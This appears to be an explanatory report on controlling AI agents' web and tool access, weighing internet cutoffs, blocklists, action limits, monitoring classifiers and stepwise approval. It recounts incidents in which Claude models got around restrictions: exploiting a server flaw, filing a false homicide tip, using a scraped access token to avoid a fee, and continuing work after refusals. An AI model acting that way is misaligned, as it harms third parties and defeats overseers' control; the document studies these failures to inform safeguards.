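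Different tests can give very different impressions of the same model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, lists a rate below 0.01% of completions (individual model responses) for getting around restrictions, and a rate of 18–25% for destructive behaviour in Claude Code tests that began with text supplied by the testers. The tests measured different behaviour under different conditions, so the difference in units doesn't fully explain the gap. Even a low rate per completion can produce a much higher rate per session. If a session has 300 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, about 3% of sessions will include at least one case.

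### Cutting off the internet or blocking sites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude's unintended actions on real websites and servers, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
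- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms. On 18 July the model filled in a police form about an unsolved murder, falsely suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene. Anthropic discovered this more than ten weeks later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

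Anthropic said that all the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It still turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents occurred, how many transcripts it had reviewed or what share of runs was affected. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how many incidents a cutoff would prevent with how many harmless tests it would disrupt.

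Blocking individual sites, as Claude Code already does in ordinary use, would have disrupted less work. Saxton (2026), in *The limits of Claude's web access*, found that before Claude Code fetches a page, it sends the site's hostname, such as example.com, to Anthropic, which checks it against a blocklist. In Saxton's small, informal tests in September, Claude Code refused to fetch pages from the BBC, Reddit and The Economist. Because the check uses only the hostname, it cannot allow one page on a site and block another. Blocking the police website would have stopped the false tip, but it would also have prevented the model from reading about the case.

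A blocklist would also have had to include the right sites beforehand, and nobody could have listed every unsuitable form on the web before a test that used random pages. In other cases, the agent had a legitimate reason to visit the site. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was trying to use a scientific tool hosted by a university. When it could not reach the tool, it found a script that would return any file on the server, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Blocking the whole site would have prevented this but also made the original task impossible.

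A limit on types of action can be more precise. An agent allowed to read pages but not submit forms can read about a murder but cannot submit a tip to the police. However, read-only access would not have prevented every case. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to read data from a database without paying the required fee.

Turning off the internet covers all these cases without anyone having to predict them. But it makes some tests impossible, since Anthropic gives Claude internet access in certain evaluations to see how well it handles real tasks. Customers who use an agent for research or shopping would also lose much of its value. A cutoff can also fail. In the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic described in September, testers told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it anyway.

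Anthropic has also tried stopping individual actions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the request before it runs, ends the whole task and alerts a person.

If a classifier ends the task whenever it flags an action, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, it will end about 18% of harmless tasks that have 200 actions. Blocking only the flagged action lets the task continue, but it also gives the agent a chance to look for another route. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Suppose an agent has three harmful ways to reach its goal and the classifier has a 90% chance of catching each attempt. If the classifier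 ends the task after catching one, a harmful attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. If it blocks only the action and the agent tries the next route, the chance rises to 27%.

In a study by Salerno and colleagues, a developer refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but carried on with the work, and the developer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The researchers recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or every way of achieving the same result.

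Anthropic later built more tooling, which blocked all the October cases in the company's tests. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the tooling would block new cases. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October report, Anthropic also thinks it might have avoided some failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. The company adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it combines training with classifiers and other safeguards.

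### How agent steps differ from people and places

An agent's action that covers many items can raise some of the same problems as a prediction about a household or an area. A reviewer who approves deleting a whole folder may miss the one file that someone still needs, just as a reviewer who sees only a household's highest score may not know which child it belongs to. Blocking a whole website also blocks its harmless pages, just as patrolling a whole city block affects residents who have done nothing wrong.

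But an agent takes its steps in order, so someone can check the result of one step before allowing the next. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has misread the instruction about old files and will delete the wrong files in all 20 folders. The user could let it delete one folder, check the result and then approve the other 19. If the user always notices the mistake, the expected loss falls from 10 files to half a file, with only two approvals. This check would help much less with unrelated errors, because the user would learn little about the rest from a correct first folder. It is also seldom possible for a single police raid or air strike, where the first action may already cause the harm.

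Agent steps also depend on one another more directly than predictions about different people usually do. Refusing one request can change what the agent tries next, and two steps that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, so a reviewer who checks steps one by one can miss a problem that is obvious from the sequence. For example, when Claude Mythos 5 read the settings file of a local government's property map, it found access tokens, which it then used to send requests directly to the server behind the map. A reviewer who saw only the first step might reasonably have approved it as a request to read a public file, and one who saw only the second might have taken the token as a sign that the agent had permission.

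Developers can also change what an agent's actions do by redesigning its tools. For example, a developer could replace the delete tool with one that moves files to a holding folder for 30 days. The agent could then move all 1,000 files in one action, and staff would have a month to notice a missing file and restore it. The delay would not help with a file that people need only once a year, such as a tax record, unless someone checked the folder within the 30 days.
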